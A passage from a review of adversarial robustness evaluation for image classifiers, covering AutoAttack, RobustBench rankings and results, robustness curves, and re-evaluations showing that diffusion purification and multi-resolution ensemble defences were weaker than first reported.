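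The attack therefore searches widely at first and then refines its best result. The rule contains constants, such as the three quarters, but Croce and Hein used the same values for every network, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. APGD with cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

The loss function can also make PGD fail. As defensive distillation showed, multiplying a network's scores by a large constant makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish without moving the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses the difference between two scores, which keeps the gradient from vanishing in this way but still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein divided that difference by another one:

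loss = −(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 10 for the correct label, 7 for the runner-up and 4 for the next label, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the loss. The denominator includes the third-highest score because if it were the difference between the top two, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

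AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps to find any wrong answer.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the ratio loss aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a minimum-norm attack, treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as locally flat, much as DeepFool does. It also tries nine targets.
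4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the network misclassify, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

### What happened to the published accuracies

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 49 networks without randomness, it gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points of a result that a PGD variant had needed 180 restarts to reach. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 networks and more than 30 points below it for eight.

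The next table shows five CIFAR-10 networks. Carmon and colleagues added extra photographs to adversarial training. Atzmon and colleagues changed the training objective, as did Pang and colleagues. The k-winners-take-all network is of the type described earlier. The budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

| Network | Clean | First reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
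|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

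Every attack did badly on at least one of these networks. The cross-entropy attack left the Pang network with 89.48% accuracy, while two other attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. Against the k-winners-take-all network, FAB failed on every image and random search worked best. The Atzmon network's cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

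For networks trained with plain adversarial training, the corrections to robust accuracy were usually 5 points or less. Several supposed improvements needed much larger corrections and fell below the original PGD method. One network by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Weak attacks therefore accounted for much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020, but for very little of the robustness reported for plain adversarial training.

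Croce and Hein also tested nine cases of randomized defences, using gradients averaged over 20 draws. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. For ME-Net with adversarial training, they measured 26.3%, compared with the 32% that Tramèr and colleagues had measured.

They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as proof of robustness. The k-winners-take-all network shows why, since running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

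### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a leaderboard. It ranks networks against a white-box attacker, separately for each data set and norm. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32×32 photographs in 100 categories) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows an average change of about 2.3 levels per value, compared with up to 8 under the L-infinity budget. Separate rankings cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

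To enter, a network must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must generally not be zero, which excludes defences that round pixel values.
- It must give the same output each time for the same image, which excludes randomized defences.
- It must not run an optimization loop while classifying, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

These conditions exclude the main sources of gradient masking, so AutoAttack is more reliable on the networks that remain. A high rank therefore compares a defence only with others of a kind that AutoAttack can test. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can genuinely improve robustness and planned to relax the conditions once reliable tests existed.

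Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained network, which the maintainers test. A network can appear temporarily without its weights, marked as unverified. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish, which is a known sign of masked gradients. The maintainers also invite outside attacks, and RobustBench lists each network's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

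*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detectors recognized nearly all of AutoAttack's perturbed images. People often notice changes of this size too. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner had shown that attacks designed to do so often need only slightly larger perturbations. The criticism is a good reason not to call these perturbations invisible, but it does not undermine the comparison between classifiers.

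### The best results by year

The table shows each year's most robust new CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, from the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic network.

| Year | Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
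| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | WideResNet-A4 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The 2019 leader classified more than half of the test images correctly under attack at 8/255, so the median smallest perturbation that known attacks could find for it was above 8/255. The original PGD-trained network had 44.04% robust accuracy, so its median was below 8/255. Essentially the same attack produced all of these figures, so a change in testing cannot explain the rise in robust accuracy.

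The list had no entries from 2025 or 2026 when it was last updated in May 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July study of every adversarially trained network on the leaderboard, also found none newer than 2024. The gap may reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress.

Bunzel names a different leader, a 2024 network called MeanSparse, with 75.28%. On RobustBench's list, MeanSparse is second with 73.10%. Bunzel probably used AutoAttack's result, while the list uses the lowest accuracy from any attack. If so, a better attack on MeanSparse alone changed which network came first.

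In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on ten adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photographs. The best accuracy under attack was 32.2% among the networks from 2019, 39.1% for 2020, 46.0% for 2022, 53.8% for 2023 and 53.9% for 2024. The ten networks are a sample, so the leaderboard's record may be higher. Accuracy above 50% means that the median smallest perturbation was more than four levels for at least some of the recent networks, compared with about one level for the ordinary ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked.

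### What raised the results

Croce and colleagues found that the best entries were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. Comparing pairs of similar networks on the RobustBench list gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed.

Extra training images made the largest difference. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 that scored 57.14% with only the CIFAR-10 training images and 65.87% with additional photographs. In 2021, the same team reached 66.10% with the same design and 100 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with images from better diffusion models. Their training method also differed in other ways, so the better images may not account for all of the 4.6-point gain.

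Larger networks helped less than newer synthetic images did. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% with the 2021 images and 67.31% with the 2023 ones, about 3 points behind the larger network in both cases. The benefit of a larger network also depends on the amount of data, because a large network is more likely to overfit when trained on few images. The study that set the 2024 record scaled up the network and the synthetic data together, and predicted that further gains would level off.

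Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights during training instead of the final weights, which smooths out fluctuations between updates. One network design on the list scored 62.54% with averaging and 61.56% without it. Early stopping keeps the version of the network that was most robust on held-out images, because robustness to new images can fall late in adversarial training even as the training loss improves.

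### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of the best ordinary network for the same data set and that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to similar ordinary network |
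|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary network overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because that network may be much larger or use a better design. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 networks. For those, the gap ranged from 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 under L2 to 14.0 for CIFAR-100. These figures can understate the loss, since many robust networks trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts did not have.

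The averages include many older, weaker networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. The gap for the top ten was still 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet, so the loss of clean accuracy has become small only on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three data sets.

Combining networks can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robust training. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and one that is more accurate on clean images, reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

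### When robustness curves cross

Each figure on the leaderboard is one point on a robustness curve. If two curves cross, which network ranks higher depends on the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives an example with two small networks that classify 28×28 greyscale images of clothing. One was trained against perturbations of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, and the other against perturbations of up to 0.2. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps and three restarts.

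| Test budget (L-infinity) | Network trained at 0.1 | Network trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |

The first network is slightly more accurate than the second without an attack and slightly less accurate at 0.1. A leaderboard with a budget of 0.1 would show them as nearly equal, but at 0.2 one misclassifies almost every image while the other still classifies two thirds correctly. The middle row alone would therefore mislead anyone who wants to know how large a perturbation must be to fool each network.

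The ranking of leaderboard networks also changes with the size of the perturbation. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues measured 71.1% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues and 58.9% for one that Maini and colleagues had trained against three norms at once. At larger budgets, the network by Maini and colleagues scored higher.

### Measuring the whole curve

Tracing a robustness curve with AutoAttack is slow because it needs a new run for every budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve at once. But it is hard to know whether a minimum-norm attack found the smallest perturbations. AttackBench, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by running many attacks on the same network with the same limit on computation. For each image, it keeps the smallest perturbation that any of them found. The resulting curve is called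 the attack frontier, and an attack is better the closer its curve is to this frontier.

AttackBench compares curves by the area under them. Over the whole curve, this area equals the average size of the smallest perturbation needed to fool the network on each image, with images that it already misclassifies counted as zero. For example, if one image needs a perturbation of 2 and another needs 6, the curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 2 and then at 50% up to 6. The area is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which is the average of 2 and 6. A stronger attack finds smaller perturbations and so produces a smaller area.

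AttackBench's index measures how much of the possible reduction in area under the robustness curve an attack achieves. If a network has 90% clean accuracy and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 1, an attack that never succeeds leaves an area of 0.9. If the area under the frontier is 0.3 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.36, the index is (0.9 − 0.36)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.9. An attack that matches the frontier at every budget scores 1.

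Scionis and colleagues extended this method from single attacks to combinations. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure. They allowed random restarts and attempts to reach particular wrong labels. A simple procedure divided a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network) among the attacks, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack would improve the average index most per extra query. They used 17 networks to build combinations with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the combinations on 13 other networks.

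With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 networks under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. These comparisons slightly favour the combination, because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curves by drawing straight lines between ten budgets. At the standard budgets, where the two can be compared directly, the combination lowered accuracy under L2 by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. It cut one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under L-infinity, the norm used for the 8/255 and 4/255 rankings, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average, so the combination found almost nothing on these 13 networks that AutoAttack had missed.

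All the attacks in the new pool rely on gradients, so their results could agree just because a defence masks its gradients and makes them all fail. The frontier also remains only an upper bound on the true curve.

### Ranking defences without a fixed budget

To compare networks, Scionis and colleagues define a second frontier, the defence frontier, which records the smallest perturbation that fools the hardest network to fool on each image. A network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. Both areas are averages of smallest perturbations, so a score of 80% means that the network's average is 80% of the average from choosing the hardest network to fool for each image.

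This ranking can differ from the leaderboard even among top networks. At the standard budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network by Cui and colleagues had 67.8% robust accuracy and one by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5%. But the Gowal network had the larger area, 87.7% against 83.8%, so the smallest perturbation needed to fool it was about 5% larger on average.

Scionis and colleagues also reran the AutoAttack ranking at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places over the range. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of this movement carries little information. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones nearly every network's accuracy is close to zero, so tiny differences can move a network several places. Changes in order between networks that still have substantial accuracy matter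 more.

Changing the norm has an even larger effect. The Gowal network, first of 20 under L-infinity, came 16th under L2, 14th under L1 (the sum of all changes) and 13th under L0. Networks trained to resist changes to a few pixels ranked near the top under L0 and near the bottom under L-infinity. A claim that one network is more robust than another therefore needs to specify the norm, even when the comparison covers every perturbation size.

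A single area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A network that resists small perturbations well but fails quickly at larger ones can have the same area as one that declines steadily. The score also depends on which networks are compared, since adding a more robust one raises the frontier and lowers the other networks' percentages.

### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Two studies from 2026 looked for weaknesses that robust accuracy does not show. Durgule recorded each step of PGD on 3,000 images per network to test whether an attack's path reveals more than its result. At a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks that classify clothing had similar average losses after the last step, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness. The comparison is weaker evidence for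 this than it looks, because the losses come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks also have similar accuracy.

At the first step, successive gradients pointed in similar directions for the network trained at 0.1, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average was only 0.20 for the more robust network, so smooth, consistent gradients are not a sign of robustness. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the most robust one still classified many images correctly after all 20. Durgule studied one small network design and did not run AutoAttack.

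Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted weak points and tested how easily an attack could find them. As canaries, they used 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen because they seemed to lie close to a decision boundary, and replaced each correct label with the most plausible wrong one. After adversarial training, the network gave 67.40% of the canaries their planted label. Jung and Szyller then used 20-step PGD to look for perturbations that restored the original label.

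At 8/255, the attacks succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries that the network had learned. Attacks of the same size fooled the network on only 36.82% of the ordinary test images it had classified correctly. At 4/255, 61.13% of the canaries had changed back. Other defences with similar robust accuracy differed more on this test, with success rates of 88.59% for MART and 64.29% for TRADES.

The network's predictions on canaries should be easy to change, because it has learned labels that contradict what the images show and the attack pushes it back toward the correct answers. The high success rate therefore does not estimate the risk for normal images, but it does show that average robustness over test images can stay almost the same while a network has very little robustness at some points. Jung and Szyller used PGD for both tests, so their results concern weaknesses missed because of which images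 were tested, not perturbations that AutoAttack fails to find.

The pattern was similar for randomized smoothing, where the average certified L2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, the planted images. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the proofs held, but on average they covered much smaller perturbations for canaries.

### What a sound robustness report contains

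The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues still applies, and later work adds to it. Researchers should name the norm and the image resolution, measure the robustness curve with several minimum-norm attacks, and give the median smallest perturbation. They should also include AutoAttack's result at the standard budget, so readers can compare the results with earlier work. AutoAttack's result is not enough by itself if the defence breaks any of RobustBench's three conditions or triggers AutoAttack's warning.

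Researchers should report a robust network's clean accuracy next to that of an ordinary network with the same design and training images. Only they can easily make this comparison, because they have the training code and data. They should also state how many extra or synthetic images they used.

The number of test images limits how finely anyone can rank networks. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an accuracy of 73.7%, it is about 0.4 points, and the top two networks on the RobustBench list are only 0.6 points apart. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but a slightly better attack could erase a difference that small. Researchers who claim that people would or would not notice the perturbations need to test that with people.

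## 2021 to 2026: defences that standard attacks could not judge

RobustBench excludes defences that randomize their answers or run an optimization loop while classifying, because AutoAttack is unreliable on them. Researchers kept proposing defences that use randomness or extra computation, and often tested them with AutoAttack anyway. Two of these defences reportedly kept over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to or above the best leaderboard result at the time. Attacks later designed for each defence fooled it on most images within the same perturbation limit.

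AutoAttack averages 20 gradients against any randomized defence, though some defences may require more. When a defence adds computation, calculating an exact gradient requires storing the results of every intermediate step. These may not fit in memory, so testers approximate the gradient and may get it wrong.

Randomness also makes it unclear what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a defence misclassifies a perturbed image in 20% of runs. A test that runs the defence once will usually count the image as robust. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

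### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to remove a perturbation before an ordinary classifier receives the image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did this with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the input x:

√α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is normally distributed noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

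For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used the first tenth of the full noising process. With the usual settings, α is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, which is large compared with a perturbation of 8 levels. They proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases, but too much noise would also erase the object, so the method has to stop early. The proof does not show that the two kinds of image are indistinguishable when it stops, so some perturbations may survive.

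DiffPure does not require retraining the classifier or knowing the attack. In one CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues measured 70.0% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 70.9% at an L2 budget of 1. A network trained against L-infinity attacks scored 49.0% and 19.2% at the same budgets.

In the main comparison, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier had an accuracy of 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, had 65.24% under the same attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was between 40.93% and 44.39% with three different classifiers.

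When Nie and colleagues removed the noise by a deterministic method, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggested that randomness makes the defence more robust. But the result could have raised doubts, because accuracy would also fall if randomness had been preventing the attack from finding useful gradients.

### Errors in the gradients

Standard software calculates a gradient by storing every layer's activations and working backwards through them. DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times per image, so storing them all is impractical. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the denoising process. This method needs little memory but is accurate only if numerical errors stay small.

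Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated gradients through a shortened process with fewer, larger denoising steps, then tested the resulting perturbations on the full defence. They used PGD and averaged 20 gradients at each attack step. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

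The choice of attack also affected measured accuracy. With the shortened process, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. Random changes in the loss may also cause AutoAttack's step-size rule to choose poor step sizes.

BPDA, the approximate-gradient method that had broken several defences in 2018, was also too weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that BPDA assumes purification brings an attacked image close to the clean one. Lee and Kim tested it on GDMP, a purifier that can use the input as a guide at each denoising step to preserve the picture's content. Under BPDA, GDMP scored between 74% and 76% whether it used no guidance or either of two kinds. Under the better attack,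 it scored 38.44% without guidance, and 24.06% and 6.88% with the two kinds, so guidance had made the defence much weaker, which the BPDA results did not show.

An attacker can calculate exact gradients by saving only the image after each denoising step and recomputing the steps one at a time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in earlier attempts to do this:

- **Rounding:** The denoising software and the gradient code could round the time of each step differently. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, the resulting error grew as large as the gradient itself.
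- **Missing paths:** With guidance, the input affects every denoising step directly. Earlier code ignored these effects.
- **Mismatched steps:** One attack calculated its images with small denoising steps but its gradients as if the steps were larger.
- **Too few samples:** Earlier studies typically averaged 10 to 20 gradients, but the average kept getting more stable up to about 64.

The missing gradient paths mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its whole gradient runs through the paths that earlier code ignored, so the original attack had almost no gradient to use. Kassis and colleagues reduced MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy from a reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even when the defence purified each image 128 times and took the most common answer.

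### One purification or many

The next table shows how the measured accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on the attack and on what counts as success.

| Study | Gradients and attack | Classifier | What the attack must fool | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | One purification | 63.60% |
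| Lee and Kim | Shortened process, PGD | WideResNet-28-10 | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10 | Any of 20 | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack | WideResNet-70-16 | Any of 10 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack | WideResNet-70-16 | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
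| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack | WideResNet-70-16 | Majority of 128 | 47.72% |

*ADBM* (2024) reports a separate test with full gradients, in which DiffPure's accuracy was 45.83%. Three studies with different code therefore put its accuracy between 45% and 49% when the test uses one purification, more than 20 points below the original figure.

The 17.19% result needs more caution. The attack could take up to 100 steps, and after each one Kassis and colleagues purified the image ten times and stopped at the first wrong answer, which gave the attacker up to 1,000 chances. They measured clean accuracy, 89.06%, with only one purification per image, so some of the gap between the two figures might appear even without a perturbation. The majority-vote results are a fairer comparison because the same rule applies to clean and attacked images. With ten purifications, accuracy was 91.02%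 on clean images and 39.45% under attack.

The right criterion depends on how people use the defence. A spammer can resubmit a message indefinitely, while a login system can block someone after a few failures. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already argued that testing one purification underestimates the risk from repeated submissions, and that averaging gradients over all random runs weakens an attack. They proposed concentrating on the vulnerable runs instead. In their tests, where any failure among ten purifications counted as a successful attack, this reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for the standard attack.

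Kassis and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to faulty gradients in the standard attack. After they corrected both attacks, the majority-vote accuracies were 38.28% and 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. For GDMP, the standard attack was clearly better.

### How much robustness purification adds

Purification makes an ordinary classifier harder to fool within a per-pixel limit. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no accuracy at 8/255, while DiffPure with a majority vote kept 39% to 48%. That is less than half, so the median smallest successful perturbation must be below 8/255. Adversarially trained networks had a median above 8/255 by 2019.

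Adding purification to an adversarially trained network can make it less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with more accurate gradients. Under PGD, one adversarially trained classifier was 69.03% accurate without purification, 58.24% with it, and 52.97% when the purifier added more noise.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, because random noise hides such smooth changes less effectively than isolated ones. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The attack kept the learned perceptual distance LPIPS below 0.05 but had no norm limit, so these results do not show that perturbations within 8/255 are enough to defeat DiffPure.

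Kassis and colleagues cite earlier work to say that this threshold guarantees imperceptibility, but they did not test the images on people. The evidence on LPIPS showed that a low distance does not establish that a particular change is invisible. The attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%, so its success does not depend on purification being paired with an ordinary classifier.

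### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make networks robust without adversarial training. Their defence shrinks a 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4, enlarges the copies back to full size, and gives all four versions to the network together. It also adds noise and randomly shifts the position, contrast and colour of each copy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the way small eye movements give people many slightly different views of an object.

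The defence also uses the network's inner layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of a 152-layer network, classifiers attached to most of the earlier layers still recognized the original object, so they combined the predictions of many layers.

A simple average would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the others. Suppose four layers give "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 2, while a fifth gives "cat" 0 and "dog" 40. The average scores are 4 for "cat" and 9.6 for "dog". Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, works differently:

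1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The first four layers now give "cat" 0 and "dog" −3, and the fifth gives "cat" −40 and "dog" 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it. Both highest scores are already 0 here, so nothing changes.
3. Use each label's third-highest score. This is 0 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", so the answer is "cat".

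CrossMax can also mislead a gradient-based attack, because its result depends on only a few layers at a time. Raising one layer's score can change which layers those are, but the gradient reflects only the current selection, much as in the k-winners-take-all defence.

The best version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it reached 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack's version for randomized defences, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The leading networks on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding light adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%.

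The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The results table lists lower accuracies after the two attacks, 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The higher headline figures probably come from running the defence again on the attacked images, since new random changes can restore the correct answer. At 37.32%, the CIFAR-100 ensemble without adversarial training would not have beaten the leaderboard.

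### The re-evaluation and its own error

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack could find perturbations that were known to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every test image had a nearby image with a different label. The original attack found such a nearby image for only 60% of the test images.

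They then attacked the version of the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released. PGD worked much better when they computed the perturbation on a copy that averaged the layers instead of using CrossMax, then applied it to the real defence. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on 100 images at 8/255. The four PGD rows are cumulative.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
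| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of PGD and a modified APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Most of the accuracy that remained under AutoAttack was therefore due to masked gradients. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger and adversarially trained versions because those networks and their training code were not public.

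An earlier version of the re-evaluation had reported accuracy near zero, but its attack exceeded the perturbation budget. The attack ran in rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured perturbations of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.54/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255.

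Unlike the failures described so far, this one made a defence look weaker than it was. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every perturbation stays within the budget. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and used a separate program to check that they stayed within it.

Fort responded to the first version, before the corrected figures appeared. Using a stronger network and an attack that stayed within 8/255, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the 13.6% for the released version but, if the true figure is close to 20%, still less than half the original claim.

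### Recognizable perturbations as evidence of robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. Attacks on their ensemble could turn a blank image into a recognizable picture of the target class. Attacks on adversarially trained networks have similar effects, so this looked like evidence that the ensemble relied on the same features as people.

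The re-evaluation found counterexamples in the same network, where some successful perturbations looked like noise. Others had recognizable content, including one that changed the network's answer from "cat" to "dog". Zhang and colleagues point out that perturbations against ME-Net, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues weakened in 2020, were also interpretable. Robust networks often have interpretable perturbations, but these do not show that a network is robust. Even when an attack finds a large change that produces a recognizable picture, a much smaller, noise-like change may also work.

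The way an attack builds its perturbation can also produce recognizable content. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that adding together changes at several resolutions produced interpretable images even from ordinary pretrained classifiers. This method makes broad shapes easier to create, so its images don't represent everything that can fool the network.

Fort replied with a different objection, that some successful attacks within 8/255 also change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Most people labelled a perturbed house as a road and a perturbed sea as a mountain, as the network did. If many successful attacks change the label people would give, counting them all as errors underestimates how well the network agrees with people.

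Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The short list of labels may also have made people more likely to choose the network's answer, and the note does not report what the audience said about the unaltered images. Testing the objection would require randomly selected attacks, the original images as a control, and an option to give no label.

### Who tests the defences

Evaluation has become harder partly because the defences take a lot of computation. With ten purified copies, one attack step on DiffPure takes about 17 seconds on the graphics processor that Kassis and colleagues used. Attacking 256 CIFAR-10 images for 100 steps each would take up to five days, or less if some attacks succeed and stop early. At ImageNet resolution, a single step with eight copies takes about 75 seconds. These long run times encourage small test sets and short attacks, both of which make results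 less reliable.

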